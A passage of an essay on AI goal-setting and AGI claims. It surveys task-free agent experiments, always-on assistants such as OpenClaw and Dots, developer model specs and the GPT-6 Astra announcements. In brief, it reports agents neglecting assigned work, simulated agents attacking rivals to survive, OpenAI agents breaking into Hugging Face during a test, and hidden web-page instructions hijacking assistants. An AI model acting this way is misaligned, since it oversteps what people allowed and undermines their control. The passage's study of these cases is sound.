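Chen and colleagues judge by paradigm cases, but Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), a group of 33 researchers, had already tried to quantify how far AI is from AGI. *A Definition of AGI* defines it as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built over more than a century by analysing which test results tend to go together.

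The list has ten domains, each worth 10 percentage points and divided into narrower abilities with their own points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, gives 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to feedback. GPT-5 earned 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0 on these, for a total of 7. The AGI score is the sum of the ten domain scores, and only a system that scores 100 percent counts as an AGI.

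| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

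OpenAI has since released newer models, so these scores only describe its models from 2023 and 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight each domain equally to reward breadth. With different weights, GPT-5 might have scored 45 or 70 percent. The weights don't affect which models reach 100 percent, however, because that requires full marks in every domain.

None of the listed abilities is the ability to start a task or choose a goal. Planning means devising a series of actions "to achieve a specific goal", and the tester supplies the goal, such as visiting three European cities in 14 days and meeting a friend in one of them. The list uses the word "unprompted" for applying a user's preferences without a reminder, but only as a step within work the user has requested. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes that the structure of the definition excludes autonomous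 agency, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't state in the definition whether performing well when prompted is enough for AGI.

The ten domains probably omit initiative because they come from human intelligence testing. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces them to a table of 16 broad human abilities, from which Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones. Initiative wasn't among the 16. In an intelligence test, a person answers an examiner's questions. Psychologists developed these tests to compare people, who all have aims of their own, and a list of abilities made for that purpose could easily miss something that every person has and a machine might not.

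Marcus signed both this definition and the reply to Chen and colleagues that mentions autonomous goal-directed behaviour. The two are compatible, since a definition with 33 authors is bound to be a compromise. But he then needs a reason for adding a requirement that isn't in the definition's list of abilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both set standards that a system could meet without initiative, but they reach opposite verdicts on models released within about a year of each other. Better models explain only part of the disagreement. GPT-5's most obvious gap was that it couldn't store new long-term memories, and one such gap is enough to fail Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-domain standard. Chen and colleagues require only sufficient breadth and depth. A reader on Daily Nous compares the models' forgetting to Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and doubts that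 such a deficit rules out general intelligence in people or models. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about Chen and colleagues' comment, describes human-level intelligence as "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the title's question is yes in one sense and no in another.

If choosing good goals is one of those abilities, researchers could test for it as they test for the others. They could give a model a laboratory's recent results and budget, ask what the laboratory should investigate next, and have experts compare its choices with those of working scientists without knowing which were the model's. One scholar on Leiter Reports tried something similar informally, asking ChatGPT questions to see whether it would arrive at the insights in an unpublished project on three philosophers. It did not, but one person's trial of one product in early 2026 is very weak evidence. Even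 a good result in the laboratory test would not show whether the model is disposed to choose goals unprompted, because it would have chosen only when asked. To find that out, researchers have to let it run without giving it a task.

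## Experiments in which models were given no task

Even an experiment with no task needs a prompt, so researchers write a program that repeatedly calls the model with instructions that don't specify what it should do. The results depend partly on how strongly those instructions, and the tools and notes provided with them, suggest a particular activity.

### Eighteen runs with nothing to do

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models in cycles:

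1. A program sent the model a fixed set of instructions, along with its earlier messages and reasoning.
2. The model could save, read, search and delete notes that lasted from one cycle to the next. It could also send messages to a human operator, who answered but did not start conversations.
3. The model ended the cycle with a private note to itself, and the program immediately called it again.

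The instructions described the model as "an autonomous, task-free agent designed for continuous exploration" and included the line, "You have no external task and can do what you want." They also stated that it existed in cycles and "must proactively choose what to explore". Szeider ran each model three times, with ten cycles per run, and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

| Model | Carried out projects | Experimented on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
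|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one run, o3 started with ant colonies and invented a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave repellent trails as well as attractive ones. It wrote a program to test the idea. Since it couldn't run code, it worked through the program in text and found four bugs. Gemini incorrectly predicted its own first action in the next cycle. Opus wrote about whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced, then applied the question to itself.

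The differences between models are probably real. If each run had drawn its pattern at random from the overall mix of seven, four and seven runs, at least three of the six models would have shown one pattern in all three runs only about 3 percent of the time. But this calculation treats the runs as independent, and Szeider used settings that left little to chance in choosing each token, so three runs from the same instructions could easily start out alike. Grok's runs still differed, so the settings didn't force a model to repeat itself.

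The operator also influenced some runs. When Gemini asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to see "what emerges" when an agent is free, and Gemini then chose emergence as its first topic. In another case, after the operator mentioned being mortal, Opus ended the run by reflecting on how limits give life meaning.

No agent asked for more abilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. This is some evidence against a general drive for self-preservation, but the agents could only write notes and messages, so they had little opportunity to show one. Agents might behave differently in other environments. *OpenLife* (2026) cites a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami in which agents short of resources sometimes put their own survival ahead of assigned tasks and attacked competitors.

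Szeider thinks the patterns probably come from the models' training and not from self-awareness. The models' descriptions of their inner lives can't show whether he is right. He gave each run's record to all six models, as if it were their own history, and asked them to rate their conscious experience from 1 to 10. Ratings for the same record could range from 1 to 9.

### Two copies of Claude in conversation

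Two copies of a model can continue a conversation without an operator, because each reply becomes the other copy's next prompt. For the Claude Opus 4 system card, a May 2025 report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic connected two copies and gave them opening prompts such as "You have complete freedom".

In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the copies of Claude soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most were exchanging spiritual phrases, emoji or blank space. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation. One conversation contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations tend to settle into, and said it had not intentionally trained Claude to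 behave this way.

Nobody gave Claude the aim of reaching bliss, and Claude may not have had that aim either. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that training gave Claude a slight leaning towards such subjects, which grew as each copy responded to the other. Even if neither copy has an aim, when each reply is 10 percent more effusive than the last, the tone becomes about twice as strong after 7 replies ($1.1^7 \approx 1.9$) and about 17 times as strong after 30 ($1.1^{30} \approx 17$).

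Another Anthropic result supports this explanation. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual stage. If they had been trying to reach that state, they would have had a reason to continue.

But Claude also reached it within 50 turns in about 13 percent of automated safety tests, in which the model had a specific task or role. The tendency was therefore strong enough to displace assigned work. This doesn't show that Claude had a goal, since people also drift off the subject in long conversations without planning to.

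Later Claude models tended to discuss other subjects. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online digest of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a repeat of the experiment with seven models and varied opening instructions. Consciousness was the most common main topic for Claude Sonnet 4, at about 72 percent, and for Opus 4, at about 35 percent. The Opus 4 figure is compatible with the earlier 90 to 100 percent, which counted all conversations that explored consciousness at all. Opus 4.6 most often discussed performativity, and Haiku 4.5 the conversation itself. *Section 7*, from the same digest, reports that Mythos Preview most often discussed uncertainty, and that 55 percent of its conversations ended in coherent loops of self-reference instead of bliss. These differences suggest that a model's most common subject depends on details of its training, not only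 on its ability.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found similar differences between companies' models when they assigned the subject. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns, and converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and style. Conversations between two copies of the same model ended in a region of these numbers characteristic of that model, whether the copies took opposing sides or had neutral roles. When different models talked, each tended to move towards the other's region, and Claude Haiku had an especially strong effect on its partners. Because models had characteristic end points even when someone else chose the topic, these end points look more like habits of expression than goals.

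Some convergence may come simply from models replying to each other. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two models received only a starting sentence, with no system instructions or shared memory, and many of their conversations became repetitive. The experiment cut replies off at 50 tokens, often mid-sentence, which may have affected the result.

### Free weeks in the AI Village

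The AI Village, which the research group AI Digest has run since April 2025, gives each agent its own computer, internet access, a stored memory and a place in a group chat. Staff usually set a goal, such as raising money for charity, but they sometimes declare a holiday or ask the agents to choose their own goals.

AI Digest's *Holiday* reports that four agents wrote a science fiction story of more than 160 sentences during a holiday in May 2025. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) reports that in October one agent made computer art, another archived research papers and a third tried to build a program to fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote these summaries, and AI Digest warns that they may contain mistakes.

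The agents' choices were less free than they look, and people prompted some of their persistence as well as giving them the opportunity to act. In October, the organiser ruled out documents, spreadsheets and bug reports, and later had to tell agents to stop waiting around. Some agents worked on personality-test data that week, two weeks after staff had assigned them personality tests. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) reports that in December GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 chose to empty their inboxes, which the organiser had suggested as a side project. Two Claude models chose to correspond with people about philosophy, as Szeider's results might have suggested. In February 2026, the starting message in AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) urged agents "not to sleep, wait, or monitor".

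The Village's best evidence of an unprompted goal is work by o3 that nobody wanted. In August 2025, staff asked the agents to complete as many games as they could, but AI Digest reports that o3 spent the week looking through its browser history for a spreadsheet. The agents had no assigned task the next week, and AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* describes o3 looking for a spreadsheet called the "Environment Matrix". It searched the browser's database and emailed the help desk. When administrators replied that the spreadsheet had never existed, o3 started rebuilding it.

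The search by o3 looks more like pursuit of a goal than the spiritual conversations do, because o3 tried several ways around an obstacle and continued after staff had assigned other work. But o3 may have begun the search to complete an earlier task, then continued after that task ended because of its stored notes. In its review of 2025, AI Village says that OpenAI's agents often neglected assigned goals in favor of spreadsheets, although GPT-5.2 had not done so. It also warns that it can't tell which habits come from a model and which from that model's history, because it ran only one copy of each model, with one memory.

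An agent given a loose goal can also take unwelcome actions without having any goal of its own. Willison describes how a Village agent sent an unsolicited thank-you email that angered its recipient. Staff had asked the agents to perform acts of kindness, so although nobody prompted the email itself, it served a goal that people had chosen.

### What happens when the setting changes

An agent that is given an empty computer and told to decide for itself what to do will often write software. *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments* (Ou, 2026) describes an informal test with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. For 42 rounds, each agent chose a goal, worked on it and restarted. Claude always built Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow and die, while Codex always built a to-do list. The themes stayed the same when Ou repeated the test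 on a fresh computer.

Ou compares these choices to samples from the model's prior, meaning the probabilities it uses when the prompt gives it almost no information. A to-do list is a standard programming exercise, so Codex may just have produced the most familiar kind of project. Opus also brought up the Game of Life in one of Szeider's runs, where it could only write about it. The overlap is suggestive, though Ou doesn't say which version of Claude he used. He also found that one sentence telling Claude to spend 80 percent of its effort on existing work and 20 percent on exploring made it develop the simulation in more depth instead of adding shallow features, but didn't change what it worked on.

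The agents in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) were less uniform. Thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 spent 30 hours on a simulated island and took up a variety of activities despite identical starting conditions. Every hour, the program reset the island but kept each agent's notes and programs. Five more agents had shorter instructions and no file describing their disposition. This comparison is useful, but it can't show which of the two changes matters because both were made at once.

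*Wu-Wei in the Machine* (2025) proposes societies of agents that have no external rewards and act out of curiosity. As with the novelty-seeking game programs, the designers would supply the curiosity, even if the agents chose what to be curious about.

*Read and Ignore* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that what models do without a task depends on the setting. It placed agents based on ten models in four public-service scenarios, with records to read and instructions that left the task open. The agents read the records in 96.9 percent of these runs but produced something or chose a task in 18.7 percent, and 80.3 percent of the runs counted as idle. When the agents received an explicit task, they produced something in 86 percent of runs but read the records in only half.

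The agent stated that it needed an instruction in 32.4 percent of the open-ended runs, but in only 1.2 percent of runs in a sandbox without the public-service setting. The agent may infer from a workplace that somebody is in charge and ought to be asked, and from an empty sandbox that it should find its own activities. If so, the activity of Szeider's agents shows how models behave in one kind of setting, and the same models might mostly wait in another.

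An agent's past also affects how it behaves. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of 50 agents, each woken at intervals by a timer. In one test, an agent kept the instructions describing its personality but received another agent's memory and conversation history. It then behaved like the other agent. One of the two agents had already fallen silent, and an agent that received its memory took no actions.

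### What the models contributed

| Study | Instructions | Tools and memory | What kept the model running | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szeider | Explore; do what you want | Notes, messages to an operator | A new call after each of 10 cycles | Topic and method |
| Anthropic | Complete freedom | The conversation so far | Replies from the other copy | Topic and tone |
| AI Village, free weeks | Choose a goal, sometimes with exclusions | Computer, internet, memory, group chat | Scheduled sessions, reminders from staff | Projects |
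| Ou | Decide what to do | Computer, files from earlier rounds | A restart after each of 42 rounds | What to build |
| *Is this machine playing?* | General instructions, usually with a disposition file | Simulated island, notes, programs | Hourly restarts for 30 hours | Activities |
| *Read and Ignore* | Open-ended | Public-service records and files | Repeated turns | Whether to do more than read |

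Different models did different things with the same instructions, so their behavior clearly depended partly on the model. But people started every run, kept it going and usually asked the model to find something to do. o3 came up with its ant algorithm itself, but it did so while following Szeider's instruction to explore, so the algorithm is weak evidence of an unprompted goal.

Three explanations for the models' choices are plausible, and more than one may be true. The models may have stable preferences, may be imitating what people have written about AI, or may be doing what the instructions seem to ask for.

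To test the last explanation, researchers could remove "exploration" and "must" from Szeider's instructions and give the model a way to stop the calls. If GPT-5 then stopped at once, its earlier projects would look like compliance. Anthropic varied the wording when it repeated the experiment, but it still told the models at the start that they could act freely. The idle runs in the public-service scenarios already suggest that instructions and setting explain a good deal of what the models do.

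It is harder to test whether a model is imitating stories about AI. Szeider's instructions describe an autonomous agent that exists in cycles and is observed by an operator, which could easily be the start of a story about a machine wondering what it is. Ko and Geiping discuss the related idea that the "assistant" a model plays is an incomplete character, which the model fills in from its training text. Researchers could keep the program and tools but describe the model as a retired librarian with a free afternoon. If Opus still wrote about the nature of its own mind, imitation would be a less likely explanation. A better but much more expensive test would be to train two otherwise similar models, one without any text about AI.

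A stable preference should persist when the wording and tools change, and the model should be willing to give something up for it. Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4 pairs of tasks and found that it preferred "free choice" tasks to prescribed ones, but the model didn't have to give anything up to choose between them. Researchers could instead take away a tool that an agent needs for a project it has chosen, and see whether it works around the problem or switches to something easier.

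Researchers could also test whether the preference comes from the model or from its notes. Szeider replaced the model after the tenth cycle, but only to collect the ratings of conscious experience. If Opus continued from GPT-5's notes and dropped the project for philosophy, that would suggest the preference comes from the model. If it finished the project, the notes would be the better explanation.

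The most direct test of whether an agent has an unprompted goal would not ask it to choose what to do. After the agent finished an assigned job, its notes would be erased and it would be run repeatedly with only the time of day as input. It would still have its tools and could stop the runs. If it kept returning to the same self-chosen project across many fresh starts, and found ways around obstacles, neither its instructions nor its memory would explain why.

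## Assistants that run all day

Companies now sell assistants that, much like the experiments with no task, use a program to keep calling the model when nobody is typing. Unlike the experiments, these assistants have access to a customer's email, calendar and accounts, and are supposed to be useful. The easiest assistant of this kind to examine is OpenClaw, free software that people run themselves, because its documentation gives the exact timer and prompt.

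### OpenClaw's heartbeat

OpenClaw connects a language model to a user's files and to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Its developers call the timer a "heartbeat". According to OpenClaw's documentation, it works like this with the default settings:

1. Every 30 minutes, the harness decides whether to call the model. It skips the call if the agent is busy with another scheduled job, or if the user's checklist, a file called HEARTBEAT.md, exists but is empty.
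2. Otherwise it sends the model a fixed prompt, in the place where a user's message would normally go. The prompt instructs the model to read the checklist and follow it strictly, and adds, "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats."
3. The model reads the checklist, which might include an item such as "anything urgent in inboxes?", and uses its tools to find out.
4. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a set code and the harness discards the reply. Otherwise the model writes an alert, which the harness sends to the user if the user has chosen somewhere to receive it.

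At one call every 30 minutes, the model receives up to 48 prompts a day, none of which a person typed that day. If a user limits the heartbeat to between 9 a.m. and 10 p.m., the maximum is 26. Users can also give each task its own interval. If the only task is a calendar check every two hours, the harness makes 12 calls over a full day and skips the other 36.

Most of these calls may achieve nothing, but they still cost money. According to the documentation's estimates, a heartbeat that resends the full conversation history uses about 100,000 tokens, so 48 a day would use 4.8 million. Starting a fresh session each time cuts each call to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, or at most 240,000 a day.

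An alert at four in the morning is an unprompted start, and the checklist that the user wrote is the standing instruction behind it.

Two options weaken this connection to what the user wrote. If the checklist file is missing, not just empty, the heartbeat still runs and "the model decides what to do". This is close to Szeider's experiment, but Szeider told his agents they had to find something to explore, while OpenClaw's prompt gives the model an easy way to do nothing.

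The user can also let the agent rewrite the checklist when it goes out of date. Suppose a mother asks the agent to watch for emails from her son's school. The agent adds the school's website to the list. It then adds the weather forecast, because snow closes the school, and a local news site that reports on snow. Each addition serves her original aim, so none is an unprompted goal, but after a few months the agent could be working mostly from instructions that no person wrote or has read. If it kept checking for snow after her son had left the school, she could at least open the file and look for an old instruction that explained why.

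### From a daily briefing to constant background work

OpenAI's first widely available step in this direction was ChatGPT Pulse, a modest feature from 2025. According to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT Pulse delivers daily personalized research*, it prepares a set of updates each day, which might include a draft agenda for a meeting or a reminder to buy a birthday present. Users can tell Pulse what they want to see, and each day's updates disappear unless the user saves them as a chat. Because the user decides what to do with the updates, an unhelpful one wastes little more than the time it takes to read.

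In June 2026 Altman told business customers to prepare for much more active AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees "proactive AI" as the next big phase* reports that he described chatbots as the first phase of AI products and agents as the second, and expected "constantly running proactive AI" to come next. His reason was that most people don't know how to use AI well, and most customers don't adopt even the impressive uses OpenAI shows them. He imagined a customer who wants an agent connected to all of a company's information, without having to learn what it can do.

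The investor and blogger Siegler (2026) makes a similar argument in *Profoundly Proactive*. People who can ask for anything may be overwhelmed and ask for nothing, and those who arrive with one idea often stop once they have tried it. An assistant needs no goals of its own to make suggestions, which avoid both problems and could also help the man with the headache who doesn't think to ask about his boiler.

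Agents are more profitable than tools in general, but OpenAI has a further commercial interest in an assistant that looks for work. Such an assistant uses more tokens than one that waits, as Chaco Prensa's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026) points out in its account of a TechCrunch report. A customer who pays by the token would pay for every check the assistant makes, including the ones that find nothing. Altman said at the same event that the cost of AI had become "a huge issue" for customers, and that Uber had spent its AI budget for the year in the first quarter.

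By the autumn, Google, Meta and OpenAI all had an assistant of this kind. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* compares the three. Each runs on its company's computers, so it can keep working when the user's device is off.

| Assistant | What starts its work | What it keeps | When the user decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Pulse | A daily run | The user's guidance on topics | After reading the updates |
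| Gemini Spark | Requests and ongoing instructions | Documents and calendars it maintains | Before it spends money or sends email |
| Muse | Requests; it also sends suggestions | Details from earlier conversations | When a task needs a decision or approval |
| Dots | Requests, schedules, events and regular background research | Context across conversations, and private notes | Before purchases and saved sign-ins; other limits are adjustable |

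Google describes Spark as a 24/7 agent, but the examples Shivam gives mostly involve carrying out instructions, such as copying information from Gmail into a spreadsheet and keeping it up to date. To do this, Spark has to take many steps without a prompt and sometimes start work without one when new emails arrive, but the user has already specified the job.

Meta's Muse does more to suggest tasks. Siegler describes a feed of ideas and direct nudges about things in a user's inbox and calendar. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that the app was downloaded about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*. Meta monitors Muse with a separate system, Sentinel, and lets users choose which apps Muse can reach.

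A user can give Muse permission to act, but a shop can still refuse it access. Amazon blocked Muse from its marketplace as an unauthorised agent and raised concerns about how it handled customers' login details, which Meta disputed. Meta has also tested using human contractors to make some of the phone calls that Muse could not manage, so work that seems automatic may involve a person.

### What Dots may do unasked

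OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. At first, customers on more expensive plans could use them, but Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended them to its Plus plan on 2 December.

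The dot's permissions depend on whether a user assigned the work. When a user assigns a task, the dot can operate its browser and computer. It can also run scheduled checks, such as looking through a calendar every morning. When it has no assigned work, it does what OpenAI calls proactive research. At regular intervals, it reviews the sources it can read and its information about the user, investigates how it could be more useful and makes suggestions.

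Proactive research has the strictest limits. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, citing OpenAI's help pages, reports that the research tools can read connected sources and save private notes. They can't directly send messages to other people, change content through connected apps, or control a browser or computer. Neither the user nor the dot can lift these restrictions.

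The limit is sensible here because the dot has the least evidence of what its user wants when nobody has asked for anything. But the restrictions cover only the research tools. If the dot finds an unpaid invoice overnight, it can't send a reminder during the research. What it does afterwards depends on OpenAI's ordinary checks and on the user's Custom Rules, which define what the dot may do on its own. If the user has given it wide permission to deal with late invoices, it may deal with this one before the user wakes up.

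The private notes are a weaker point because users can't read or edit individual memories. Disconnecting an app stops new access but doesn't erase what the dot has already saved from it. The only way to erase memories is to reset the dot, which deletes everything, including its scheduled tasks. OpenClaw's user can open the checklist and see why the assistant is checking for snow, but a dot's user has no similar way to trace a strange suggestion back to the note behind it.

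Approval can also cover more than it seems to. Once a user approves a saved login, the dot stays signed in to that website until the session expires or the user clears its cookies. According to Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*, purchases through ChatGPT's own wallet need approval and a biometric check, but a dot can also make approved purchases with cards saved on shops' websites. The article advises users to state that a budget is a limit, not permission to spend.

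OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts. This matters partly because a web page can contain hidden instructions for an AI that reads it. OpenAI says its protections reduce this risk but don't remove it. If a dot followed instructions that a stranger had hidden in a page, its user might reasonably call the action unprompted, even though the stranger had prompted it.

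### When help is worth an interruption

An assistant that acts unasked will sometimes be wrong. Whether it should speak up depends on how likely it is to be right and on what each outcome is worth. If a useful alert saves $B$ minutes, an unwanted one wastes $C$ minutes, and $p$ is the probability that an alert is useful, then alerts are worth having on average when

$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

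Siegler suggests that an assistant might save him five minutes on a task. If an unwanted alert wastes two minutes, alerts save time overall as long as at least 29 percent of them are useful. Suppose the assistant also sends emails by itself, and a good email saves five minutes but a badly judged one takes two hours to fix. At least 96 percent of the emails would then have to be good. The companies' rules roughly follow this pattern, since their assistants can make suggestions freely but usually need permission to spend money or write to other people.

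Frequent checking makes it harder to reach even the lower figure. Suppose OpenClaw checks 48 times a day and three of those checks find something the user would want to know. If it reports 90 percent of the useful items and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the other checks, it sends about 2.7 useful alerts and 2.3 unwanted ones a day, so just over half are useful. If it checked every ten minutes and found nothing more useful, it would send about seven unwanted alerts a day. The useful share would fall to 28 percent, slightly below the point at which the alerts are worth having.

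These numbers are invented, because public accounts of the new assistants are mostly anecdotes. Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's product team for businesses, said that an early version of Dots warned him about a meeting three minutes before it began. He also described an engineer at a drone company whose dot detected a failed service, analysed the problem and brought him information before he had noticed anything. TechCrunch tried Dots and found that it anticipated calendar conflicts and deadlines, though not always in time. Siegler, who has tested both Muse and Dots, says that the suggestions amaze him almost every day, and thinks both products avoid being annoying or "creepy".

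The engineer's story shows that an assistant that starts work without a prompt can be very valuable, but not how often that happens or how many false alarms he had received before. Embiricos was also promoting his own product, and Siegler is an enthusiast who chose to connect his email. Missed opportunities to warn a user are even harder to count, because the user may not realise that the assistant could have given a warning.

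A company could test fairly easily whether an assistant's alerts help users. It could have the assistant prepare alerts as usual but withhold a random half of them, then compare how often users missed deadlines or had to correct mistakes with and without the alerts. It could also ask users which alerts they would rather not have received. Download counts can't replace this test because they reflect curiosity about an assistant, not whether it interrupts people at the right moments.

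Requests for permission also interrupt the user. Embiricos said that OpenAI had received complaints about Dots' cautious early settings, which made the assistant ask constantly, and that it would adjust them. There is good reason to, because people who have to approve everything may stop reading what they approve. But the complaints also put pressure on OpenAI to let a dot do more without asking, before anyone outside the company has published how often it gets things right.

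### The developers' rules on initiative

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and both expect the models to do more than follow instructions literally. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, has five values: being faithful to human intent, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, respecting people's ability to make their own choices, and acting with care.

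In an earlier version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) already asked its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate. The new Spec gives more detail on how a model should handle its guesses. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes an example in which a user asks for chicken pad Thai from any nearby restaurant, and the model finds an old order that mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to ask whether to add a note about the allergy before it places the order, rather than order without asking or add the note silently. OpenAI accepts that the model looks at past orders unprompted, but wants the user to decide what to do with the result.

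OpenAI applies the same principle to predictions about what someone will want later. A model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its forecast of her decision as a decision she has already made. This matters for an assistant that OpenAI advertises as presenting work "sometimes before you even think to ask". Under the Spec, a dot may prepare such work and offer it, but it needs better authority than its own prediction to act on it.

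The user can loosen some of these limits. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), citing OpenAI's list of changes, reports that controlling side effects is a user-level principle in the new version. Someone who wants a dot to tidy an inbox aggressively can therefore accept more side effects than OpenAI would by default. Mowshowitz explains that the principle previously had the highest level of authority, which users can't override. He regrets the change but reports that the practical difference may be small.

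OpenAI is much less flexible about goals. It writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is its own aim, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". This is stricter than a ban on unprompted goals, because it also rules out an aim that OpenAI holds itself and could easily have given its models. OpenAI's reason is that if a model chose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what was good for society, the company would be in the position of judging morality for everyone. The Spec also requires models to support people's efforts to oversee, correct and shut them down, so a model may not protect its own work by making itself hard to stop.

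Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's reliance on rules with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one a user asked about, but not necessarily to fix them. Anthropic also asks Claude not to take drastic actions on its own that the people directing it have forbidden, or would forbid if asked. That last condition is useful for an assistant working at night, because nobody will have listed everything it mustn't do, but it depends on Claude correctly predicting what people who are asleep would forbid.

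Both companies therefore let their models take steps without a prompt, and let them start work without one if people have authorised it or can decide what happens next. Neither wants its models to pursue goals that conflict with human control. These are statements of what the companies intend, and OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. In July 2026 its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which no version of the Spec would have allowed.

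The restriction on goals also achieves less as the goals people supply get broader. Altman's imaginary customer gives the agent only one instruction, "Be useful to me". An agent with that instruction could start almost anything, from paying an invoice to reorganising a department, and correctly claim to be pursuing a goal a person had given it. In practice, its limits would have to come from more specific rules about what it may read, spend, send and change without asking.

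## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within days, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, both suggested that AGI was here. Astra's best results show how well a model can work out what to do when nobody explains the task. In July, other OpenAI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. Many people took this as a sign that AI was starting to act on its own, and it shows how far agents may go beyond the task they are given.

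### What Brockman and Huang said

According to Information Age, Brockman told reporters at the launch that people will later date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and added, "I think it might be about this model". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

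Brockman came closest to defining AGI in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded just before the launch. He called it "this blurry thing" and said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise. He cares most about whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to what the user needs, by whatever method. A model that saves notes and reads them later could qualify, even if its weights never change.

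Brockman's test is much looser than the Charter's "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most valuable work. Even a thermostat that learns when a household gets up adapts to its users' needs. Brockman obviously means something far more general, but he doesn't say how general. His test also doesn't require a system to act without being prompted. He said in the same interview that human oversight and control must last forever, so people would presumably still set his AGI's aims.

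Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September without defining the term. Roytburg reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) that Huang credited Astra with achieving AGI after training on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. According to TechSpot, Huang added that another 400,000 would soon come online. Nvidia makes money when AI companies believe that more chips will bring better AI, so Huang had a commercial reason to make the announcement, whether or not it was true.

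He had made a similar claim in March, that time using a specific definition of AGI. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked how soon AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang replied, though he pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to stay that valuable. Fortune (2026) notes that few researchers accept this definition, because a system might build one successful company without most human mental abilities.

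But Fridman's test would require more initiative than anything Brockman or Huang mentioned in September. A founder has to notice that customers are leaving, find out why and change the product, and nobody tells her when to begin. A system that did this would often act without a prompt, even if a person had told it to found a company. Huang pointed to the success of OpenClaw, the free assistant with a heartbeat timer. Its popularity shows that people want such agents, but people built it, so it is not an example of AI starting a business.

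Huang seems to have lost interest in the term "AGI" between his two announcements. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* reports that he called the term effectively meaningless shortly before his post about Astra.

### Disputes over the standard

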